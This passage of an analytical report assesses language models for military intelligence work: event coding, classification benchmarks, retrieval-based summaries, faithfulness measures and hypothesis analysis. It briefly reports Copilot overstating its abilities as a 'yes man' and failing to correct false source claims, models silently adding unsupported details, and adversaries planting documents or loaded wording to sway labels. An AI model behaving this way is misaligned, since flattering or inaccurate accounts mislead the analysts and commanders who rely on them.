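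A dictionary-based coder has one list of actors and another of verb patterns. Given "Rebel forces shelled an army post near Darvesk on Monday", it finds the verb "shelled" and looks up its code, 194 (fighting with artillery and tanks). It takes the actor before the verb as the source and the one after it as the target, and writes a record with rebels, army, 194, Darvesk and Monday's date. The same method can record "The opposition leader attacked the prime minister over fuel prices" as a violent clash, unless someone has added a pattern for verbal attacks.

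DARPA applied event coding to military planning in its Integrated Conflict Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began in 2007. ICEWS coded millions of news stories and used the resulting counts, along with other data, to forecast rebellions, international crises and other upheavals for US commands. GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) is a public database of machine-coded events going back to 1979, updated every 15 minutes. Neither shows how many events really happened. In GDELT, one event produces a separate row for each pair of actors and each event code, so *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) counts distinct web addresses instead of rows to estimate how much coverage a conflict received. That count still includes the same agency story reprinted by different newspapers. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) avoids much of this duplication by having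 people code the events, at a much higher cost per event.

The brigade has the same problem with the copied post. A standard check splits both texts into short runs of words and divides the number of runs they share by the number of different runs across both texts. Suppose the news item reads "12 lorries reportedly crossed the road bridge at Darvesk on Tuesday" and the post is identical except for "20" and "Darwesk". Each text has ten word pairs. They share seven of the 13 different pairs, so the similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. If the program has already linked the two spellings of the town, they share nine of 11 pairs, and the similarity rises to 0.82. Independent witnesses are very unlikely to choose the same words in the same order, so one text is almost certainly a copy of the other.

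If the writer of the post had rephrased or translated the news item, few word pairs would match. Vector search would still place the two texts close together, but it would do the same with accounts of the same convoy by two independent witnesses. Analysts then have to check which text came first and whether both contain the same odd detail or mistake. A language model can list such details quickly, but it cannot rule out that two differently worded reports both come from a third that the staff has never seen.

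### Extraction by instruction

Staff using a language model do not have to fix the categories in advance. A prompt can ask for every river crossing in a report, its location and condition, the heaviest vehicle to have used it, and the exact words that support each entry, with "not stated" where the report doesn't give the information. If the commander asks about ferries the next day, the staff changes one line of the prompt. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes a similar change from keyword filters and taggers, which were predictable but inflexible, to large models that can take on a new task from a written description. It also finds that researchers have studied collection and analysis far more than the verification of model output.

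The correct entry for the news item would give the condition of the bridge as "not stated", because the item mentions only that lorries reportedly crossed. A model may well write "open", which is a judgment and not reported information. As a simple safeguard, an ordinary program can check whether the supporting quotation occurs in the report and reject the entry if it does not. This catches invented quotations but not real ones that the model has misinterpreted.

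### Tests on conflict texts

ConfliBERT, which American researchers released in 2022, is the usual standard for comparison. It is a version of BERT, Google's neural network for labelling text rather than writing it, trained on news and expert writing about politics and conflict. It has 110 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested it against eight other models on 2,000 attacks from the Global Terrorism Database. Each model had to assign each attack to one or more of nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping or hijacking. An answer counted as accurate only if it included every correct type and no others.

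| Model | Fine-tuned on labelled attacks? | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | yes | 79.7% | 0.71 |
| Confli-mBERT | yes | 75.8% | 0.58 |
| ConflLlama | yes | 72.9% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 65.9% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 61.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 56.5% | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | no | 51.9% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | no | 31.3% | 0.21 |
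| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | no | 31.1% | 0.22 |

The fine-tuned models had a large advantage because about 170,000 older attacks, labelled in the same database, were available to train them. The other models were given only the names of the nine categories, without definitions or examples. Gemini matched the fine-tuned models on bombings, with an F1 of 0.95. Its worst category was "Unknown", where it scored 0.07, compared with 0.65 for ConfliBERT. Human coders choose this label when a report does not make the type of attack clear, but the name alone does not specify how unclear the report has to be. If the sample had the same mix of attacks as the full test set, this category would account for five or six points of the 14-point gap in accuracy.

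A fine-tuned general-purpose model can also perform poorly on rare events. Confli-mBERT, which Meher made by fine-tuning a newer general-purpose model, nearly equalled ConfliBERT on common attacks but scored only 0.37 on hijackings, against ConfliBERT's 0.70. Hijackings made up 0.4% of the test set. Intelligence staffs often care most about rare events, for which they have the fewest examples.

Written definitions help general models, but only to a limited extent. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) tested nine newer models on 34 political text tasks, many with long coding instructions. On attack types from the same terrorism database, the best macro-F1 was 0.62, from GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model that got 75% of the events right. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored no higher. Hilbig used a different sample and allowed one label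 per event, so the figures are not strictly comparable with Meher's. Still, if a much stronger model does no better, the remaining errors probably have more to do with the human coders' habits than with the model's reading ability. GPT-5.5 came first on event categories derived from CAMEO, with 0.65, and reached 0.97 on forms of protest.

A model can also give the expected label without following the definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used PLOVER, a simplified successor to CAMEO that separates events by whether they have happened. An activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces is coded "threaten", the strike itself is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". Four small open models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.46 with only the category names, and 0.63 with a codebook of definitions, examples and rules for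 difficult cases. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries, with every definition unchanged, changed 21% of the answers. A staff that counts threats per week could therefore mistake the effect of a rearranged prompt for a change in the adversary's behaviour.

In the same test, a purely dictionary-based coder scored well below the models that had a codebook. The best score, 0.82, came from a specialised system that combined a language network with handwritten rules. It checks whether a report implies sentences such as "the source threatened the target", then follows a fixed decision tree to separate plans from completed actions. For this task, at least, expert rules helped more than extra instructions in a prompt.

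Loaded wording can also change a label. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested how accurately models sort events from Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, including battles and violence against civilians. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had fine-tuned on 81,000 African events were right 94% to 97% of the time, while four general models with 3 to 7 billion parameters were right 62% to 79% of the time. Muki and Owolabi then added phrases that condemned one side without changing what had happened. In the Nigerian data, adding "unprovoked" changed 21% of labels, while neutral additions changed 4%. Adding "violating human rights" to Cameroonian events changed 67% of labels, but in only six trials. One of the general models, Gemma, labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. An adversary's press office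 could use loaded wording in its statements to influence how models label events.

Fine-tuning almost removed the sensitivity to wording, but Muki and Owolabi argue that it left a bias in favour of governments. In Nigeria, their fine-tuned models applied the label "violence against civilians" about 31 percentage points less often to events involving state forces than to others. That gap could arise without bias if state forces committed fewer of the recorded attacks on civilians, so missed attacks are better evidence. One fine-tuned model missed real attacks on civilians 7 points more often when state forces were involved, while the difference for the other was small enough to be chance. Mistral, a general model without fine-tuning, missed them 22.5 points more often.

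All the general models in these tests were smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026, so a staff could now do at least this well. It would still need to test models on its own material. Hilbig recommends labelling 100 to 300 cases by hand and trying several models on them before choosing one.

### What Microsoft's services could support

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), of Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft's assistant Copilot what armed forces could do with language models, then examined which of those uses a developer could build from Microsoft's commercial cloud services. They presented the study, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, at a NATO symposium in May 2025. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, with training data up to October 2023, so their observations describe a model from 2023–24 that is now several generations old.

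Johansson and Riihonen started from a list of applications that ChatGPT had produced for an earlier author, and questioned Copilot on each field in turn, including simulations, situation reports, intelligence analysis, logistics, medicine, information warfare and surveillance. They call Copilot a "yes man" because its answers presented nearly every use they asked about as realistic. It took long questioning to get answers acknowledging that a language model is a poor tool for monitoring network traffic in real time, or that a cloud service might be of little use to troops without a connection.

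Copilot was also inconsistent, suggesting different applications when given the same questions on different days. In one conversation it listed wargames as a suitable use and later described them as entirely unsuitable. In another it would not process PDF files, though it later did so without trouble. When the researchers pointed out that its sources did not contain what it claimed, it failed to correct the sources and eventually suggested that the researchers do their own research. When asked only how to counter an adversary's information warfare, it also discussed how to conduct information warfare.

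Copilot did much better when it had a text to work on. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and condensed a drone operation transcript of thousands of lines into a coherent incident report. Johansson and Riihonen did not score the answers or count how often each fault occurred, so the study gives no error rates. The method is also limited, because a model asked about its own abilities can only repeat or extend what people have written about such models. It is still useful for a buyer to know that Copilot's advice about what it could do was much less reliable than its work on a document it was given.

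The second part of the study compared two Microsoft products. Azure OpenAI gives developers access to the language models behind ChatGPT, which they can adapt through prompts, document search or fine-tuning. Azure AI Language is a set of text-analysis services that detect a document's language, tag names, pick out key phrases, find personal data, label opinions as positive or negative, and summarise text. Some of its services, including name tagging and text classification, can learn a customer's own categories from labelled examples.

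Johansson and Riihonen concluded that the military could use language models for summarising and drafting with little development work. They judged name tagging, key-phrase extraction, classification and question answering ready for use as components of larger systems, but not as complete applications. They doubted that language models would add much to existing logistics software, and rejected using them for real-time surveillance.

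The text-analysis services were less suited to military use. In late 2024, the ready-made tagger recognised people, organisations and places in 20 languages, including Arabic and Russian but not Ukrainian or Persian. It recognised dates and quantities in only nine languages, which did not include Arabic or Russian. The entity-linking service connected names to Wikipedia articles, so it was little help with villages or militias that had none. The fine-tuning service first screened the customer's training data and stopped if it found too much violence, as it might in almost any collection of combat reports. Johansson and Riihonen expected that a military buyer could negotiate the removal of this filter.

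They also judged that language models needed too much computing power to run outside large data centres, whereas customers could already run many of Microsoft's text-analysis services on their own disconnected servers. That difference has since become smaller. Hilbig ran five open language models on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the best averaged an F1 of 0.65 over the 34 tasks, against 0.67 for the best commercial model. The gap was wider on complicated tasks with many categories.

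### Where the older tools still win

Small trained models are far faster than generative language models. Meher's Confli-mBERT classified 37,709 attacks in five and a half minutes on a consumer MacBook, a rate of a million reports in about two and a half hours. At the speeds Hilbig measured on a similar machine, the fastest language model would need about a week for a million short texts and the most accurate one about 40 days. Commercial services are quicker because they can process many requests at once, but they charge for each. Hilbig's prices imply about $240 per million texts for GPT-5.4-nano and $4,300 for GPT-5.5. Meher spent between $5 and $15 on computing to fine-tune Confli-mBERT, and running it afterwards costs almost nothing. However, people had to label the training data first, and the Global Terrorism Database is the product of decades of such work.

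Results from older tools are also easier to reproduce. A keyword search or dictionary coder gives the same result for the same text every time, and in practice a small trained model saved on the staff's own computer does too. Meher points out that companies update or withdraw commercial models without notice, so a count from February may be impossible to reproduce in March. Keeping a language model on a local machine solves that problem, and setting it to always choose the most probable word removes most of the randomness. Even with both measures in place, Meher and colleagues found that reordering the codebook changed a fifth of the model's answers.

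Unlike conventional classifiers, language models can also make format errors, such as inventing a category. Fewer than one answer in a thousand was unusable when Hilbig submitted one text at a time, but 68% of GPT-5.5's output was unusable when ten protest reports were combined in one prompt to save time.

Only the oldest event-coding methods, such as dictionary coders, use rules that staff can read. If a dictionary coder records a political quarrel as a battle, an analyst can find the entry for "attacked", see what went wrong and correct it for every future report. ConfliBERT and large language models have no such entry, so developers can only add examples or instructions and test again, and the correction may affect other answers.

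A staff can combine methods. The brigade could run a tagger and a copy check on a million incoming texts, use keyword and vector search to select the 10,000 that might concern river crossings, and send only those to GPT-5.5 for about $43. As with translation for triage, people would still have to check a sample of the 990,000 rejected texts, here for spellings that the tagger and both searches missed.

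## Summaries and sourced answers

After search and tagging, the brigade's staff may still have sixty reports about river crossings to read. A summary shortens the reading. For a sourced answer, the staff types a question, and a system finds relevant passages and writes a reply that cites them. In both cases, the staff reads text that a machine selected or wrote instead of the reports. That text is useful only as far as it is faithful, meaning that it contains only what its sources support.

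### Selected sentences and rewritten ones

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the original. Hans Peter Luhn of IBM published an early method in 1958. His program counted the words in an article, ignored very common ones such as "the", and picked the sentences in which the remaining frequent words stood close together. Methods from the 2000s compare every sentence with every other and rank a sentence highly if it resembles many others.

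Copying sentences word for word keeps "reportedly" where the writer put it, but an extract can still mislead. "It collapsed an hour later" is dangerous without the sentence before it, which named a different bridge, because readers may think the wrong bridge collapsed. A method that favours sentences resembling others also favours the claims people have copied most. If forty accounts repost the news item about the lorries, its claim goes to the top of the summary, and the account of the one eyewitness who found the bridge closed is left out.

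An abstractive summary is newly written text. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the task as distilling the key information and rewriting it concisely. Language models normally summarise this way. They can combine six reports, leave out repetition and fit the result to the commander's question. In Johansson and Riihonen's trials, Microsoft's Copilot did well at condensing single documents. But because a model predicts every word afresh, any word can be wrong. Staff can ask for exact quotations of the sentences that a decision depends on, and the model's own wording for the rest.

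### From a question to a cited answer

A prompt can hold sixty reports but not an archive of a million, so sourced answers rely on retrieval-augmented generation, a six-step process in which each step can fail.

The system first splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words. An engineer's report might name the Darvesk bridge on its first page and give the load limit on its fourth. The passage with the limit then reads "the structure can bear 20 tonnes", and a search for Darvesk will not find it. Developers reduce this problem by letting passages overlap and attaching the document's title, date and source to each one.

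Next, the system indexes the passages by their words, their vectors or both. It cannot give the model a passage that is not in the index. This morning's intercept may be missing because the index updates overnight, or a scanned letter because nobody converted the image to text.

When a question arrives, the system retrieves the best-matching passages, perhaps twenty. Many systems search in two rounds, with a slower model re-sorting the first results. In the contest described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), the best search entry merged three search methods and then re-sorted the results with two further models. *LLM-powered threat intelligence* uses a similar combination to look up hackers' methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Still, if an answer depends on three documents and the search has a 90% chance of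 finding each, it finds all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), assuming the misses are independent. Duplicates make this worse, because fifteen versions of one news agency story can take fifteen of the twenty places.

The system then labels each passage and puts them all in the prompt with the question and an instruction such as "Answer only from these passages". If the prompt leaves out the reliability grades that analysts gave the sources, the model cannot take them into account. A document planted by an adversary would also reach the model at this step.

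In the fifth step the model writes its answer and may mix in knowledge from training. If the training text describes the bridge before the war, with two lanes and a 60-tonne limit, the model may add those details to its answer even though the source report lacks them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes some departures from a source to alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they want. It describes the model as overriding its task silently, so the reader gets no sign that a sentence came from outside the source. The wording of a question can also lead the model to add unsupported details. If a user asks "When did they finish repairing the bridge?" and no report mentions a repair, the model may still supply a date.

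Finally, the model adds citations, which it predicts in the same way as the rest of the text, so they are not a record of which passages it used. A citation can lead to a passage that is on the right subject but does not contain the claim, or to one that supports only part of the sentence.

### Two summaries of the bridge reports

Suppose two systems each summarise the intercepted call, the news item and the social media post. The first writes:

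> Workers finished repairing the Darvesk bridge on Monday night. An intercepted call and two local sources confirm that up to 20 lorries crossed it on Tuesday.

The second writes:

> A local news item states that 12 lorries reportedly crossed the Darvesk bridge on Tuesday. A social media post is probably a copy, because it repeats the item almost word for word, but it gives the number as 20. In an intercepted call, a speaker describes the bridge with a word that can mean either "completed" or "done for". None of the reports gives the weight of the lorries.

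The first is shorter, reads better and answers the commander's question. It also contains the five errors that matter most in intelligence work.

| Error | In the first summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "Workers", "on Monday night" | An exact time makes the claim look well sourced |
| Omission | Only one meaning of the ambiguous word | The one hint that the bridge is unusable disappears |
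| Dropped "reportedly" | "lorries crossed it" | Hearsay becomes fact |
| Merged sources | The call "confirms" the crossing | The call does not mention lorries |
| Copy counted as confirmation | "two local sources" | One item counts twice |

A reader with the three reports at hand could find four of these errors by checking each sentence of the summary against them, but omission is harder to notice because there is no sentence to check.

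The errors can also spread if the staff files the first summary in the archive. A search the following week may retrieve it, and the model may cite it as a fourth source on the bridge. This is an automated form of the circular reporting that NATO warns of. A system can prevent it by labelling machine-written documents and retrieving only their original sources.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

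The oldest common measure, ROUGE, dates from 2004 and counts the words and short phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Like BLEU in translation, it barely penalises a single wrong word that reverses the meaning. In a pilot test of such metrics in *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a sparse summary outscored a detailed one that analysts preferred.

Newer measures check whether the source supports the text. *Thomson* (2026) includes two such tests, CoGenSumm and XSumFaith, in which a model reads an article and a summary sentence and answers yes or no to whether the article supports the sentence. Shared wording is often a useful clue in CoGenSumm, but the summaries in XSumFaith are so heavily rewritten that the model has to work out what the article implies.

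For a longer text, a program or a person splits it into single claims, compares each with the sources, and calculates

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The first bridge summary contains about six claims: that workers finished the repair, that they finished it on Monday night, that lorries crossed on Tuesday, that there were up to 20 of them, that the call confirms this, and that two local sources also confirm it. Even a lenient judge would accept only the crossing and the number, for a score of 2/6, or 0.33. The second summary scores 1.

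Splitting a summary into claims can introduce mistakes. If the program turns "12 lorries reportedly crossed" into "12 lorries crossed", it tests a stronger claim than the one in the summary. For this reason, one of the data sets behind *ElementCheck* (2026) includes people's corrections to the claims as well as their verdicts. The 400 texts in that data set average 465 words.

A text can score well on faithfulness by saying little. "Lorries reportedly crossed the Darvesk bridge on Tuesday" scores 1 but leaves out the call. Researchers therefore also measure coverage, the share of the important facts that a text includes. Coverage takes much more work to test because somebody has to list those facts first.

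An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per summary. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a summary with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), so a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The RAGTIME contest comes closest to the work of an intelligence staff. Each system received a request that explained what the reader wanted to know and why. The system then searched about four million news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian and wrote a report in English with citations. Assessors from the US standards institute NIST judged reports of up to 2,000 characters, about 300 words, on 34 requests. They counted a sentence as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it.

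In the entry with the highest support score, 64% of sentences passed. No entry covered more than about 23% of the facts the assessors wanted, which is fewer than four of the roughly 16 per request. A fact counted only if the sentence containing it was properly cited, so weak citations lowered both scores. The entry with the highest coverage came from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University, but only 31% of its sentences passed. The organisers' baseline had the best balance, with 23% coverage and 55% support.

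These scores may be somewhat too low. Because of an error in distributing the work, people judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 sentence-citation pairs. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the rest so strictly that the scores closely track those the entries would have had if every pair not judged by people had failed.

A fully automatic judge based on Llama 3 70B, an older open model, was much more lenient than the human assessors, giving the most faithful entry 93% when they gave it 64%. It ranked the systems in a broadly similar order, so it could help a buyer choose between them, but its percentages overstate how trustworthy the top system is. The human scores do not yet support Lawrie and colleagues' conclusion that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks.

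In a test by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, language models' hallucination rates generally rose with the length of the article they summarised, and were higher for technical articles than for simple ones. The test used more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words. Vectara's detector gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. In late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The prompt had told every model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, so an instruction alone is a weak safeguard. However, the ranking depends on a single automatic detector, which may count a sound inference as a hallucination.

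Google's benchmark *The FACTS Leaderboard* separately tests models' answers from a supplied document and their answers from memory. The scores below are percentages from late 2025.

| Model | From a supplied document | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
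| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

A model that knows more is not necessarily more faithful to its sources. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor when answering from memory, but five points lower when working from a document. All the models in the table are at least a year old, and the leading developers have since replaced them, so these figures are not error rates for the best models of December 2026. But a staff cannot assume that a newer model will be faithful to its sources.

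Scores from different tests are not comparable. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, a second Vectara measure, in which a language model judges answers using errors that people have labelled. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 6.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 11.9%. On the FACTS document test, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short 26% of the time and GPT-4.1 54% of the time.

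None of these scores measures how well a model handles conflicting sources. RAGTIME's scoring rule even penalises stating a disagreement in a single sentence. "Reports put the number of lorries at 12 or 20", citing both reports, would fail because neither report supports the whole sentence by itself, although two sentences with one citation each would pass. A staff that wants to know whether a system reports disagreements has to test this itself, for example with pairs of real reports that give different numbers.

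### The review of 74 studies

In July 2026, Palmieri and colleagues looked for measured hallucination rates in research on AI for open-source intelligence and cyber investigations. More than twenty of the 74 studies they reviewed name hallucination as a concern. Only one, by Allam, measured how often the final output contained invented or unsupported statements when a complete open-source intelligence system worked on intelligence material.

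Allam's system combined Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with document search. Its hallucination rate was 4%. It got 92% of facts and 96% of citations right, and completed 89% of its tasks. The conditions were favourable because Allam had built the document collection for the purpose, whereas an operational archive would contain duplicates, rumours and gaps. Palmieri and colleagues therefore treat 4% as the lowest rate to expect. Nobody else can repeat the test because the data are private.

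FaithJudge measured a hallucination rate of 16% for the same Claude model. The two figures may not conflict, because if 4% of statements are wrong and the errors are independent, about 15% of answers with four statements will contain at least one error. The two tests also used different documents and judges.

The 74 studies in the review's title include 14 on unrelated subjects, such as quantum computing and surgery, that serve only as background. Palmieri and colleagues extracted full data from only 48. They chose the studies by expert judgment instead of a repeatable database search, and one of the systems they describe as most complete is the lead author's own. They may have missed a second measured rate as a result, but these limits hardly weaken the finding that such measurements are rare.

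Verification was a main subject of only six studies in the review, compared with 14 for collection and 12 for analysis. Decision support was a main subject of four and dissemination of two. No study tested language models on non-English material at scale. The tests with people were small, often with about ten participants.

Results depended heavily on the task. In one reviewed study, Shafee and colleagues had chatbots identify Twitter posts about cybersecurity. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.94 and the free GPT4All 0.90, but the same chatbots scored about 25% below specialised models when extracting names and technical details from the posts. Another reviewed study, by Niu and colleagues, found misinformation in 9% of 1.96 million tweets from communities that practise open-source intelligence. Even a faithful summary of those tweets would repeat the misinformation.

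Palmieri and colleagues recommend using models for collection and triage, and leaving verification, reporting and decision support to analysts. This is a reasonable reading of thin evidence. Much of it concerns models from 2023 to 2025, so it is a better guide to what researchers have not tested than to what current models can do.

### Multiple-choice scores and analysts' tasks

The review contrasts two tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024. GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of the multiple-choice cybersecurity questions in CyberMetric, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. CyberThreat-Eval takes its tasks from the daily work of analysts at a large technology company, and Palmieri and colleagues report that no model tested on it was adequate for complex attribution or operational reporting.

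The benchmark's own paper reports more mixed results. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini, and two models fine-tuned on security data. The test had three stages: choosing which articles deserve attention, searching for more information, and drafting a report.

In the first stage, the models worked through 488 articles. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.36. These figures imply that it accepted 273 articles, including 98 of the 99 relevant ones, so analysts would have had 44% fewer articles to read. This is a good result for triage, although Chen and colleagues stress the low precision, which adds work compared with a perfect filter. o3-mini was stricter, accepting 226 articles and missing nine relevant ones.

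Drafting was harder. The models found technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of hostile servers, with a precision of 0.69 to 0.88, but their precision was at most 0.35 when they matched an attacker's behaviour to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Recall on the matching task was at most 0.23. One model reported a software version identifier as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The identifier was in the article, so a check for invented text would have missed the error.

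The models also wrote two short narratives about each incident, one on who was behind it and one on how it happened. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o's accuracy was 1.5 for the "who" and 3.5 for the "how", and o3-mini's was 3.7 and 4.6. GPT-4o gave these scores, although Palmieri and colleagues describe the narratives as judged by experts. Experts had helped write the scoring criteria and adjusted them until GPT-4o agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time on about 100 examples. The "who" scores may be unreliable, because those of o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o match to within a thousandth of a point on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.

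For a military buyer, a high exam score is weak evidence of how well a model writes reports. CyberThreat-Eval tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so it does not show that current models would fail in the same places. o3-mini's large lead over GPT-4o suggests that newer models may do considerably better, at least on narratives.

### Citations, checks and samples

The simplest remedy is to require a citation for every sentence, preferably with the exact words that support it. The reader can then check one passage instead of searching sixty reports, although a cited sentence can still be false, as the RAGTIME scores show. Citations work best when each sentence is short and makes one claim. A list of five sources at the end of a summary helps very little, because it does not show which source supports which claim.

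A second model can then check whether each citation supports its sentence. On a balanced sample of 1,000 sentence-citation pairs from RAGTIME, GPT-5 Mini had a precision and recall of about 0.81 against human judgments. The organisers found about the same level of agreement when they rechecked a small sample of the human judgments, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as support.

Some facts can be checked against an outside source. Chen and colleagues' company uses a system that compares technical details in a draft with databases such as VirusTotal, which collects reports on malicious files. According to the paper's text, the system raised precision on technical traces by 26 percentage points, but the results table shows gains of 2 to 5 points. When the task was to match techniques, o3-mini's precision rose from 0.35 to 0.42, while its recall fell from 0.18 to 0.16. Stricter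 checking removed some correct findings along with the false ones. The system also found that attackers had exploited routers sold with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, a fact an expert had missed after reading several articles. A brigade could similarly check facts against a gazetteer or a table of vehicle weights.

People have to do the rest. Suppose the brigade's system writes 200 cited sentences a day, and the staff works as follows:

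1. A checking model marks sentences that their citations do not seem to support. If GPT-5 Mini's test sample was half supported and half unsupported, its scores mean that it catches about 81% of the bad sentences and wrongly marks about 19% of the good ones.
2. Analysts read every marked sentence against its source and correct 90% of the real errors, which is an assumption.
3. They also read 30 of the unmarked sentences, picked at random, with the same success.

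The table gives the expected results when 10% of sentences are unsupported at the start and when 36% are, which is the rate in RAGTIME's most faithful entry.

| | 10% unsupported | 36% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences at the start | 20 | 72 |
| Correctly marked by the checking model | 16 | 58 |
| Good sentences wrongly marked | 34 | 24 |
| Sentences that analysts read in total | 80 | 113 |
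| Errors left after they read the marked sentences | 5.4 | 19.5 |
| Errors left after they also read the sample | 4.7 | 16.4 |

Review removes about three quarters of the errors in both cases, with roughly half the reading. Errors remain in 2.4% of sentences in the first case and 8.2% in the second. If they are spread evenly, a ten-sentence briefing has a 21% chance of containing at least one error in the first case and 57% in the second. Most of the remaining errors are in sentences that the checking model passed. The true figures are probably higher, because the model and the analysts are likely to overlook the same subtle faults, such as a missing "reportedly".

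The random sample corrects few errors and mainly shows how many the checking model misses. If analysts find no errors in one day's sample of 30 unmarked sentences, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. After ten such days without an error, or 300 sentences, they can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%. The sample also shows when an update to the model or a new kind of document has made the system worse. When a decision depends on a sentence, staff should always check that sentence against the original reports, whether or not it is in the sample.

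None of these checks catches omissions, because each starts from a sentence the system wrote. To find omissions, an analyst has to answer a few of the same questions by hand, starting from the archive, and compare the results. This is slow, but it would reveal the omitted account of the eyewitness who found the bridge closed.

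## Drafting assessments and judging likelihood

The commander can learn from a faithful summary of the bridge reports that a news item mentions 12 lorries and that a speaker on the telephone used an ambiguous word. To learn whether the brigade can cross, the commander needs an assessment, in which somebody infers the state of the bridge, weighs other explanations for the same reports and states a probability. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." Staff can check each sentence of a summary against its sources, but no source contains a judgement such as "the bridge is probably open to light vehicles", so they have to check the reasoning behind it and, later, whether it turned out to be true.

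### Competing explanations for the bridge reports

Analysts under time pressure tend to settle on the first plausible explanation and then look for evidence to support it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this habit. Analysts list the possible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and try to reject explanations instead of confirming one.

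Suppose the archive search adds two reports to the news item and the intercept. In one, an eyewitness found the bridge closed on Monday, the day before the lorries reportedly crossed. In the other, an engineer who inspected the damage put the bridge's weight limit at 20 tonnes. The copied post gets no row because it is the same evidence as the news item.

| Evidence | Fully repaired | Open, with a weight limit | Closed |
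|---|---|---|---|
| News item: 12 lorries reportedly crossed on Tuesday | fits | fits | conflicts |
| Intercept: "completed" or "done for" | fits | fits | fits |
| Eyewitness: closed on Monday | fits | fits | fits |
| Engineer: limit of 20 tonnes | conflicts | fits | fits |

Heuer's method has eight steps, and a language model can help with all of them. The first is to list the hypotheses. A model can add some that the staff missed, such as that the lorries used a temporary bridge beside the damaged one. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) warns that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses and may draw analysts towards the most common interpretation, so a staff should write its own list before asking. The second step is to list the evidence, including evidence that ought to exist but doesn't. A model can pull the relevant lines out of sixty reports and point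 out that a fully repaired bridge should have produced more than one report of traffic.

In the third step, the analyst fills in the table. Sixty reports and three hypotheses make 180 cells, which a person might fill in hours and a model in minutes. A model that overlooks the day of the eyewitness's visit will mark that row as conflicting with both open-bridge columns, and "closed" then ties with "open, with a weight limit". If the staff has the model fill in the table several times, with the rows in a different order each time, the cells that change are the ones to check first.

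The fourth step is to remove rows that fit every column, here the intercept and the eyewitness, because they cannot separate the hypotheses. The fifth is to rank the hypotheses by how much evidence conflicts with them. The lorries count against "Closed", even though it fits the other three items. An ordinary program can count the conflicts, but an analyst still has to decide whether one conflict with a good source outweighs two with poor ones.

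The sixth step tests whether the judgment would change if an item of evidence were wrong. Without the news item, "closed" ties with "open, with a weight limit", and without the engineer's figure, which might predate a repair, "fully repaired" ties with it instead. The judgment therefore depends on these two reports. In the seventh step, a model can draft the assessment, including the rejected hypotheses and the reasons for rejecting them. In the eighth, it can turn the remaining doubts into questions for collection, such as whether the lorries were loaded.

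Only weak evidence supports the method. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues published an experiment with fifty intelligence analysts in 2019. They found mixed evidence that the method reduced bias, and it may have made judgments less consistent.

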